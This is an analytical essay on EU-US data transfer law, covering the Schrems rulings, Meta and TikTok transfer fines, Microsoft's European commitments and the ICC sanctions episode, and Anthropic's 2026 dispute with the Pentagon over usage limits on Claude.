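American law lets a company challenge a compulsory order in court, as Yahoo did after refusing in 2007 to comply with directives under the law that preceded Section 702. The government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day, the surveillance court ruled against it in secret, and Yahoo complied in 2008. The result for its foreign users was the same as if the company had never objected, and they learned of the dispute only years later.

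Schrems filed his complaint in June 2013, shortly after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed PRISM. The Irish regulator rejected it, citing a 2000 Commission decision that approved Safe Harbor, the forerunner of Privacy Shield. The Court of Justice struck down that decision in October 2015, in a ruling now called Schrems I, and Schrems then changed his complaint to challenge the clauses. This time the regulator provisionally agreed with him, reasoning that the clauses gave people rights against the two companies but did not bind the US authorities. It took the question to the Irish High Court, which referred eleven questions to the Court of Justice.

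### Why Privacy Shield fell

The Court held that a foreign country must in fact provide protection "essentially equivalent" to that of EU law, though it need not copy that law (paragraph 94). The standard for comparison is the GDPR read together with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (paragraph 101). By that standard, the Court found two faults in the Commission's approval of Privacy Shield.

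One fault the Court of Justice found was that American law set no clear limits on surveillance. The American surveillance court approved whole programs each year and did not examine whether the agencies had properly chosen the individuals they targeted (paragraph 179). The judges found nothing in Section 702 that limits the power it confers or protects the foreigners it may be used against (paragraph 180). Presidential Policy Directive 28, which President Obama issued in 2014, told the agencies to tailor their collection but still allowed them to collect in bulk where they had no specific target (paragraph 183). The judges concluded that neither Section 702 nor Executive Order 12333 kept surveillance to what was strictly necessary (paragraph 184).

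The other fault was the lack of a remedy. The US government conceded, when the Court asked, that the directive gave people no rights they could enforce against the US authorities. Instead it had offered an ombudsperson in the State Department, whom Secretary of State John Kerry had described in a letter as independent of the intelligence agencies. The Court noted that this official reported to the secretary and had no particular protection against dismissal (paragraph 195). It added that nothing gave the ombudsperson power to bind the agencies, and that the US government's "political commitment" to correct violations had no legal safeguards behind it (paragraph 196). The judges gave Kerry's letter little weight even though it came from the state rather than a company. They would presumably have given no more weight to the Chinese vice foreign minister's assurances about Huawei.

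In paragraph 201, the Court declared Privacy Shield invalid. It allowed no grace period, because Article 49 of the GDPR already permits some transfers without such an arrangement, for instance when the person explicitly consents.

### Why the clauses survived

The Irish regulator's argument seemed to invalidate the clauses as well, and the Court accepted its premise that they cannot bind the authorities of another country, "since they are not party to the contract" (paragraph 125). The Court concluded that the clauses may be enough by themselves in some countries, but may not be where the law lets public authorities interfere with people's rights over their data (paragraph 126).

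The court nevertheless upheld the clauses, because the Commission had never claimed that they made any particular country safe. They apply to all countries alike (paragraph 130). Their validity depended on whether they contained a working way to stop transfers once a party could not honor them (paragraph 137), and the judges found that they did. An importer that cannot comply must tell the exporter, and the exporter must then suspend the transfers or end the contract. If both fail to act, the national regulator must step in (paragraph 121).

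The clauses cannot keep an intelligence agency out, but they oblige the companies to stop sending data once they know that it can get in. Under paragraph 139 of the ruling, an importer whose law forbids it to reveal a particular request may keep the request secret, but it must still tell the exporter that it cannot comply with the clauses. The weakness is that few companies will volunteer this, since they would lose the customer.

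Paragraphs 134 and 142 make the exporter mainly responsible for checking the destination country's law before sending any data. The Commission, with a large legal staff and direct access to Washington, had examined American law twice, and the Court had rejected its conclusion both times. After the ruling, small businesses had to make the same assessment, including, for example, a dental practice in Graz that used an American booking service.

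In terms of the formula, the Court treated R, the chance that a company holds out, as close to zero wherever the law can compel the company, and looked for legal limits on D, the chance of a demand, without estimating D. The US government counted about 268,600 Section 702 targets in 2023. Even if all of them had lived in the EU, they would have been only about one in 1,700 residents. A demand for any given Facebook user's data was therefore unlikely, but Facebook, with its hundreds of millions of users, was almost certain to receive demands. A foreign ministry can expect its own D to be near the top of the range, because the statute's definition of foreign intelligence includes information that bears on US foreign affairs.

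### When encryption helps

In November 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national regulators, published recommendations on how to comply with the ruling. The final version followed in June 2021. The Board recommended that exporters list their transfers and examine the law and practice of each destination. If a destination's protections fall short, the exporter should add its own safeguards, and if no safeguard works, it should stop the transfer.

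The Board trusted encryption more than any other safeguard, but only under strict conditions. A European company may store backups with an American cloud provider if it encrypts them strongly before they leave and the keys stay with the company or with someone it trusts in Europe. An order to the provider then yields only encrypted data. This raises R even if the provider is unwilling to resist the order, because it cannot decrypt the data. Keeping the servers in Europe is not enough, since the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

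Encryption fails when the provider has to work with readable data. The Board could not envisage an effective technical measure for two such cases where the destination's authorities have excessive powers: a cloud service that processes customers' data unencrypted, and a corporate group whose foreign office looks up European records for its own business. A hosted AI model falls under the first case because it normally has to read a prompt to answer it. Encryption also fails if the provider keeps the keys. Austria's regulator reached this conclusion about Google Analytics, a tool that measures website traffic, in a decision that became public in January 2022. Google encrypted the data it stored but could be ordered to unlock it.

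The Commission issued new clauses in June 2021. They require both companies to document their assessment of the destination country's law, and the importer to challenge requests that it has good reason to think unlawful. That promise has some value against officials who overreach, but none against a demand that is lawful in the importer's country, and the Court objected to what American law permitted.

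The Board's final recommendations also conceded that an exporter could go ahead without extra safeguards if it could document that the problematic law would not in practice be applied to its data. This let exporters argue, within limits, about how likely a government demand for their data was, whereas the Court had examined the government's legal powers.

### The fines

Facebook's transfers continued for almost three years after the judgment. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Facebook's parent, by then called Meta, 1.2 billion euros, the largest GDPR penalty up to that time. Meta had adopted the new clauses and added safeguards, but the Commission found that these did not make up for the shortcomings of US law. It ordered Meta to suspend further transfers within about five months.

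The Irish regulator had not wanted to impose a fine, because it thought Meta had acted in good faith. Other European regulators objected, and the Board overruled the Irish regulator, finding that Meta had been seriously negligent. Meta complained that Europe was punishing it for a conflict between two legal systems, when thousands of other companies used the same clauses. The complaint was partly fair, since no wording in Meta's contracts could have changed Section 702. But the clauses required Meta to stop the transfers, and it chose to continue them to keep its business running.

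Ireland's data regulator applied the same reasoning to China in May 2025, when it fined TikTok 530 million euros, 485 million of it for transfers. TikTok's staff in China could open European users' data remotely, which counts as a transfer even if the data is stored elsewhere. TikTok relied on the clauses, but its own review had acknowledged that Chinese laws, including those on terrorism and counter-espionage, differed materially from EU standards. Huawei's lawyers had described the scope of China's counter-terrorism and counter-espionage work as clear and limited. The regulator found that TikTok had failed to show that the data was safe despite the Chinese laws.

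TikTok replied that it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European data and had never given them any. This denial could not help it much, because the regulator's finding was about legal exposure and did not depend on a request. Shortly before the decision, TikTok also told the regulator that what it described as a limited amount of European data had been on servers in China, contrary to what it had said during the inquiry. Even a sincere company can be wrong about where its data is, which is another reason to keep W below 1.

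### Europe's own surveillance

American officials have long objected that Europe condemns surveillance by other countries that its own states also practise. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The Irish High Court had asked whether the member states' surveillance practices should serve as a point of comparison. The Court of Justice declined to use them, explaining in paragraph 100 that EU law cannot be judged by national law. The United States therefore had to match the protections of the EU Charter, whether or not France or Sweden did. Uren (2026) writes in *Supreme Court Undermines Section 702* that, from the viewpoint of an American intelligence professional, it is ridiculous for targets of foreign intelligence to have any right of appeal.

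Defenders of the judgment reply that the Court holds European governments to the Charter too. In October 2020, less than three months after Schrems II, it ruled against British, French and Belgian rules that made telecommunications companies hand over or keep data on everyone. The dispute with Belgium continues. *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), a September press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that an advocate general, whose advice does not bind the judges, found several parts of Belgium's 2022 replacement law incompatible with EU law. European limits can sometimes protect foreigners too. Germany's constitutional court ruled in May 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect basic rights even when it listens to foreigners abroad. The Irish High Court, by contrast, had found that the Fourth Amendment, the main American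 protection against unlawful surveillance, does not cover EU citizens.

The reply is good but incomplete, because the Court's rulings cover governments only when they make companies help. An agency that taps a cable without a company's help falls outside EU law, though the European Convention on Human Rights still applies. Yet the Court counted the equivalent American practice, under Executive Order 12333, against the United States. The advocate general in the Belgian case would also let states order general data retention if companies kept different kinds of data strictly apart.

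The double standard matters more to diplomats than to a ministry choosing a supplier. A German ministry that moves to a French provider exchanges American surveillance for French surveillance, but it gains a court that both governments recognize and that has ruled against France before.

### What Washington gave up

After Schrems II, companies could change their contracts and encryption, but only the US government could change the law and practice the Court had objected to. More than two years later, in October 2022, President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which listed the purposes for which agencies may collect signals intelligence and banned others, such as suppressing dissent or helping American companies compete. The order also required collection to be necessary and proportionate to an approved intelligence priority, and required agencies to take foreigners' privacy into account.

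The order also lets Europeans complain through a national regulator without having to prove that they were under surveillance. A civil liberties officer in the US intelligence community investigates first, and the complainant can then go to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the agencies. The complainant learns only that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy, but not which. The judges come from outside the government, and the order protects them from dismissal without cause. The European Commission accepted the arrangement on July 10, 2023, as the basis for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

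| Arrangement | In force | What companies did | What the US government added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000–2015 | Certified that they followed privacy principles | Nothing that limited surveillance | Struck down in Schrems I |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | Certified to more detailed principles | Letters of assurance and an ombudsperson, on top of the 2014 directive | Struck down in Schrems II |
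| Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | Certify to similar principles | Binding limits on collection and a review court | Upheld at first instance in 2025, appeal pending |

The companies' part changed fairly little between the last two arrangements. Nash observes that the American government's actions set the current one apart. Meta's case illustrates this clearly. In May 2023 its transfers to America were unlawful despite its contracts and safeguards. In July, before the deadline to suspend them, Meta regained a lawful route because the Commission accepted the American changes, not because of anything Meta had promised.

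The order is a form of self-binding, in which a state limits its own powers. A president who dropped it would risk the EU withdrawing its approval, and thousands of American companies would then lose their simplest legal route for bringing over European data. The intelligence agencies would also lose intelligence because, as Uren explains, Section 702 collection from Europe relies on that data reaching American providers.

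The order's practical effect is less certain. Uren, who called it "Kafkaesque, but good" when it appeared, did not expect it to alter American collection materially, and in 2026 he still thought that practices had not changed much. The intelligence community recorded a single European complaint under it in 2024, so the review court has barely been tested. Perhaps few Europeans had heard of the procedure, or they saw little point in complaining when the answer would tell them nothing. The order may have lowered D only slightly while giving Europeans a legal claim against abuses that were already uncommon. That was enough for the Commission, which was applying a legal test, but it should be less reassuring to a ministry worried about its own files.

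### How well the limits have held

The order was vulnerable from the start because any later president could revoke it, and Congress never turned it into a statute. Trump has kept the order, but his administration has weakened the institutions around it. In January 2025 he dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one Republican member and no quorum. The attorney general must consult the board, an independent agency, before appointing judges to the review court, and the board also reviews how the complaints procedure works.

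Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, was the first to challenge the framework in court. He argued that the review court was not independent, that American agencies still collected data in bulk without prior approval, and that US law gave too little protection against automated decisions. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case in September 2025. It held that the review court was independent enough, partly because the oversight board had to be bipartisan, and that review after collection satisfied Schrems II. The case concerned whether the Commission's decision was lawful when adopted in July 2023, so the judges could not consider that the oversight board had since lost its quorum. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, where the case was still pending on November 19, 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially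 impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

A second problem arose in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter. It upheld the president's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although a statute allowed removal only for cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and the European Commission had cited the FTC's independence when it approved the framework. In July the European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to review it. Schrems argues that the ruling makes every independent executive authority in the United States unconstitutional. His organization, noyb, published its reaction as *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, and by August he was drafting a new challenge.

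US and EU officials disagree with Schrems. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, said at the conference Duball covered that he saw no practical effect, since the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side, not government access to data. Austin Mooney, a privacy lawyer in Washington, told Uren that Schrems's argument "seems like a stretch" because the FTC's independence had never been central to the framework.

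They are probably right about the FTC. For government access, the ruling's implications for the review court are more worrying, although the Slaughter case did not concern that court. A statute failed to protect Slaughter from dismissal, and the review court's judges are protected only by an executive order and a Justice Department regulation, both of which the executive can rewrite. Their independence therefore depends on the restraint of the government they are supposed to check, which was also the Court's complaint about the ombudsperson in 2020. Unlike the ombudsperson's decisions, the judges' decisions bind the agencies for as long as the order stands.

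Section 702, the statute at the heart of Schrems II, lapsed on June 12, 2026, after attempts in Congress to extend it failed with opposition from both parties, as ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported. Congress did not let it lapse to give foreigners the protection that European judges had wanted. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had been a mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Collection under the existing court orders can continue until March 17, 2027, and providers must still comply.

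The heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress in November to restore the power. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, describes two open questions, whether to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill and whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Neither step would give Europeans new protection. A foreign government can't infer American intentions from the lapse, since the main participants want the power back and disagree about its effect on Americans.

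If the framework falls, companies will return to the standard contractual clauses, which, as Klingvall pointed out, the Slaughter ruling does not affect. But the clauses now depend on Washington too, because exporters that use them cite the limits in Executive Order 14086 when they assess American law. Those limits protect European data whichever legal route it took. If a president revoked the order, the assessments would lose their main support, and the exporters would be in the same position as Meta in May 2023.

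## Microsoft's promises to its European customers

The standard contractual clauses required companies to stop sending data once American law kept them from honoring the clauses. Microsoft has gone further and promised European governments, many of which use its products, that it would take the US government to court. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market (the rental of storage, software and computing power over the internet), according to the chairman of a French parliamentary inquiry at a sworn hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). In the spring of 2025, after President Trump's tariffs and his claims on Greenland, European officials were asking what would happen if Washington ordered the three companies to stop providing these services.

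### What Microsoft promised

On April 30, 2025, Microsoft published five commitments to Europe. Some were business plans, such as expanding its European data center capacity by 40 percent in two years. The most unusual was a promise to contest "promptly and vigorously", in court if necessary, any government's order to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe. Microsoft also promised to write this commitment into its contracts with the European Commission and national governments. The contracts would bind Microsoft Corporation as well as its subsidiaries, so a ministry would have a legal claim if the company complied without contesting the order.

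Microsoft also promised to keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court made it suspend service. It already had two such partners: Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini had set up to run Microsoft's cloud software under French control, and Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP that was building an equivalent for Germany's public sector. A board of European nationals would oversee Microsoft's European data centers.

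In an older promise, Defending Your Data, Microsoft says it will challenge any government demand for the data of EU companies and public bodies where it has a legal basis to do so. It also says it will compensate customers if it discloses their data in breach of EU law.

Both promises are limited. Microsoft promised to contest a suspension order, but not to keep serving customers during the case or after losing it. Defending Your Data, like the similar duty in the 2021 clauses, gives customers little protection against a demand that is lawful in the United States.

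### Orders for data and orders to cut off service

Microsoft's best-known lawsuit against Washington ended with Congress changing the law. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a customer's e-mails, which Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not reach Ireland, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed. The government went to the Supreme Court, but before the Court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

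Microsoft supported the Act and said in its 2025 commitments that it guarantees the company's right to object to American demands that conflict with EU law. But the Act gives a provider fourteen days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow a demand that would require breaking another country's law only if that country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia had one when Microsoft made its claim, but the EU did not. For data from EU customers, the company has to rely on comity, a doctrine under which American judges may weigh foreign law against American interests and have discretion over the outcome.

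In their reassurances, companies rightly stress that the Act has limits. To obtain the content of e-mails or files, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause that the material contains evidence of a crime. Most ministries' files contain no such evidence. An intelligence agency that wanted those files would have used Section 702 instead.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared a national emergency can impose sanctions that forbid Americans to do business with named foreigners, without a judge's prior approval. Violators risk up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. A company can ask the Treasury for a license or sue, but the ban applies in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. The flyingpenguin blog post *The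 Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers* points out that sanctions orders apply regardless of contracts signed earlier, so Microsoft could not cite its promise to a ministry as a defense. Lawsuits sometimes succeed, however. In 2020 a federal judge blocked the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok downloads, partly because the 1977 act exempts personal communications and informational materials.

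| Order | Does a judge approve it first? | How the company can object | Microsoft promise that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act warrant for a customer's files | Yes | Ask the court to cancel or narrow it | Defending Your Data |
| Sanctions on a named person | No | Request a license, or sue while the ban applies | None clearly |
| Halt to cloud operations in Europe | Not if it rests on emergency powers | Sue | The 2025 promise to contest |

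### The prosecutor's e-mail

Europeans soon worried most about sanctions on named people, which Microsoft's promises cover least. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the Court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defense minister. On May 15, two weeks after Microsoft's announcement, Quell (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* that Khan had lost access to his e-mail. Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled the address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

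Microsoft's own accounts have shifted. It told Danish media that it had been in touch with the Court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court. This statement and the Associated Press report can both be true, since the report concerns Khan and the denial concerns services to the Court. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a senior Microsoft executive, told a British parliamentary committee that the Court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off Khan's e-mail, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which relays a report in The Register. Microsoft then asked for a change to the record and apologized for an "inaccuracy", according to Ground News' summary, *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. In May 2026 Corine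 de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, told the French inquiry under oath that Microsoft had not cut off the Court's services, and that this was all she could say.

The British government had relied on Microsoft's word. In June 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked what the episode implied for the government's own use of Microsoft products. The government answered that Microsoft had strongly denied blocking the account, so it would be inappropriate to comment further (Parallel Parliament, *Microsoft*, 2025).

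Google was more candid. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of the Court's officials, including the French judge Nicolas Guillou. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, who had also brought the court challenge to the Data Privacy Framework, asked Google whether Guillou could open even a private Gmail account. Google Cloud's head of public affairs in France, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, confirmed that he could not and said the company applies the law. A foreign official wondering about R could learn more from that answer than from a denial.

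Other people challenged the sanctions order in court. Eric Iverson, an American lawyer on the prosecutor's staff who was investigating atrocities in Sudan, won temporary protection from prosecution in May 2025. In July, a federal judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing the order against two human rights advocates. As far as the public record shows, Microsoft did not sue. It might well have lost, because the successful plaintiffs were Americans who could invoke their own freedom of speech.

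Companies may also cut off more than the law requires, because the penalties are severe and the terms are vague. The Dutch government, which hosts the Court, told its parliament in December 2025 that it was talking to service providers to prevent this. European sanctions have had the same effect. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU had sanctioned it. Microsoft restored service within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Going to court in its own country gave Nayara leverage that Khan lacked, because the Court has no national legal system behind it.

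### Testimony under oath

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. According to heise's *Not sovereign*, the senators were asking about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys for France's schools and town halls. Kunert reports in The Register that Carniaux was asked whether he could guarantee under oath that, if there were a legally justified injunction, data on French citizens would never go to the American government without French agreement. "No," Carniaux said, "I cannot guarantee that." He added that it had never happened.

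Because the question assumed a valid order, Carniaux gave the only answer an honest lawyer could, and it was consistent with everything Microsoft had promised. The answer was informative because he gave it under oath and against the company's commercial interest. At the 2026 hearing, Latombe said that Microsoft had dismissed Carniaux a few days after the testimony. De Bilbao replied that Carniaux's departure had nothing to do with the testimony.

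De Bilbao was less candid than Carniaux. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether Microsoft must hand over data once a judge has upheld the demand and no appeal remains. De Bilbao said that Microsoft contests such demands, that it had never disclosed data from European public administrations, and that it had one case involving a private company in three years. When pressed for a yes or no, she offered to reply in writing, and Chatelain took the lack of a direct answer as a yes.

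Those figures look better than the 115 warrants for content stored outside the United States that flyingpenguin found in six months of Microsoft's transparency reporting. The two could be compatible if most of the warrants concerned private individuals, whom Defending Your Data does not cover. Neither figure shows how often intelligence agencies demand data. Google's representative said that US law lets the company publish only broad ranges for those demands, such as 0 to 500. Amazon's representative said that its reports, which he described as including secret demands, showed no disclosure to the US government of data from companies or governments outside the United States. Latombe remarked that, if so, it was hard to see why Congress had passed the CLOUD Act.

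Microsoft's best answer was encryption with keys that only the customer holds, the safeguard that Europe's data regulators trust most. The option is free, but when Chatelain asked Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, how many customers use it, he did not know.

### European governments and the Court look for alternatives

The Court confirmed on October 31, 2025, that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a company that the German interior ministry founded in 2022. The Court was still using other Microsoft services when JusticeInfo looked into its situation in 2026. Its prosecutors had built their evidence system with Microsoft's help and signed a five-year contract with another American supplier, Relativity, in 2022.

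Some governments had started moving away from Microsoft earlier. France's gendarmerie switched to free software in the 2000s, and fewer than 2 percent of its workstations still have Microsoft Office, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, which summarizes the French inquiry's report of July 2026. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's e-mail system in October 2025. But France has only recently begun to move its national health data platform off Microsoft. The inquiry estimated that French public bodies spend 1.5 billion euros a year on software from outside Europe, and 1 billion of that is replaceable now, according to Cyrielle Chatelain's synthesis of the report.

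For its most sensitive data, France relies on SecNumCloud, a certificate from its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, that excludes American-owned providers. De Lescazes accepted that Google could not qualify because of its nationality and capital. Google instead supplies technology to S3NS, which the French defense group Thales controls. Google has a 5 percent stake in S3NS and no vote. S3NS obtained the certificate in December 2025, while Bleu was still waiting for it in May 2026.

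The European Commission proposed something similar for the whole EU on June 3, 2026. Its draft Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four assurance levels. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reported that the CLOUD Act makes the framework's standards impossible for American companies to meet. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso expect much less change, partly because a legal test about preserving public order would exclude some public-sector work. The draft was still in the legislative process in mid-November, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) said the draft's preference for European providers might not survive.

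The US government is lobbying against such rules. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms' Access*, reports that the secretary of state told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act and warned that the French certificate and the EU draft could exclude American companies from some government contracts. The instruction helps Microsoft's sales, but it is also evidence that the government means to keep the power that worries Microsoft's customers.

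### What a promise to sue adds

Microsoft's promise is a better signal than Ren Zhengfei's vow to close Huawei, because a ministry can enforce it. Legal fees hardly matter to a company of Microsoft's size. The greater harm would come from a quarrel with the US government, which is both its regulator and a major customer. Anthropic accepted such a quarrel when it sued the Pentagon in 2026. But Microsoft would face one only if it were ordered to shut down its whole European cloud, and no government has ever ordered that. A company that thought such an order almost impossible could sign the promise without much intention of suing.

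In the formula, a promise to sue raises R only through demands that the company can challenge and has some chance of defeating. With the earlier invented values of 0.95 for W and 0.4 for D, the pledge has a 0.57 chance of surviving if the company never holds out. If the company can challenge every demand, always sues and wins half the time, R is 0.5 and the chance rises to 0.76. If it can challenge only one demand in three, R falls to about 0.17 and the chance to 0.63. Most of the gain disappears, even though the company is just as willing to sue and just as likely to win each case.

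Secrecy reduces the gain further, because customers cannot check whether a provider keeps its promise to contest orders they never hear about. American courts can forbid a provider from telling a customer about a warrant. Microsoft sued over the practice in 2016 and dropped the case the next year, after the Justice Department agreed to limit such gag orders, generally to one year. The suit probably helped foreign customers more than refusing a single order would have, because it led the department to restrict its own conduct toward all of them.

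If a lawsuit fails, only the fallback arrangements remain, and they work best if the American company has already given up control when the order arrives. Code in a Swiss repository is less secure if Microsoft still has to grant access to it, since a broad enough order could forbid that too. Thales already has access to the code that S3NS runs, but software becomes less secure without updates. Chatelain cited an ANSSI estimate that attackers need about five days on average to exploit a new flaw, while Limantour thought it would take many months for the risks to become serious. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for twelve months if there is a problem with updates, which would give a ministry that lost its American supplier about a year to move everything elsewhere.

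## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has faced a direct demand to give up a pledge, while Microsoft has not yet had to keep its promise to fight a shutdown order. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on the military's use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, the government punished it, and the company filed two lawsuits. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which she reviewed emails, internal memos and sworn declarations from both sides.

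### The limits Anthropic kept

American defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they could also use Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

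In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

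In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can, for example, buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine these records into a profile of almost anyone. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have resolved Anthropic's objection. Its objection to autonomous weapons was more practical, and perhaps temporary, since Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for them. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

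### The ultimatum and the punishment

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

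On February 26, Amodei responded publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on X, adding that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

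The paperwork came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page risk memo March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the official letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

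Civilian agencies had already started dropping or refusing Anthropic's products. State Department staff had instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Treasury announced that it was ending all use of the company's products. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize Claude.

A government can use its purchasing power mildly by taking its business elsewhere. That would have cost Anthropic up to $200 million under the July agreement, along with some work through contractors. A designation does more damage because it also affects the supplier's other customers. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defense-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner with a multimillion-dollar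 contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

Most of the early damage came from Hegseth's order barring military contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers later conceded no statute authorized. They also told Lin's court that the formal designation was much narrower, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. It would not stop a contractor from using Claude on other work, or even from writing software for a national security system with Claude under a general license. But Hegseth had publicly announced the broader ban, and law firms were already advising contractors to reconsider their ties to the company.

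### What the Defense Production Act could have done

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Title I of the act lets the president require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defense, and to perform it ahead of other work. The Pentagon uses this power routinely, through a system of "rated" orders that the Commerce Department oversees. When an official puts a rating on an order for aircraft parts, for example, the supplier must accept it unless the regulations allow it to refuse. The supplier must pass the rating on to its subcontractors, and if it can't fill all its orders on time, it must fill the rated one first. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

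Under the Defense Production Act, a rated order normally gives the Pentagon priority in buying something a company already sells, but Hegseth wanted to change the terms of sale. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who later filed a brief in support of Anthropic, analyzed whether the act allows this. He wrote that the answer depends largely on whether the government demands the existing Claude without the contractual limits or a retrained Claude that no longer refuses certain tasks.

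The government has a serious argument for getting the existing model on new terms. The act lets it require companies to accept contracts, and accepting a contract means accepting its terms. Anthropic could reply that the regulations let a supplier reject a rated order when the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could answer that Anthropic had already rewritten the policy for the Pentagon, so the terms were negotiable. The Commerce Department can also direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

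An order to retrain Claude would have a weaker legal basis. The regulations let a supplier decline an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic does not sell the model such an order would require. The company could also argue that its training choices are a form of speech, and that the First Amendment therefore bars the government from dictating them.

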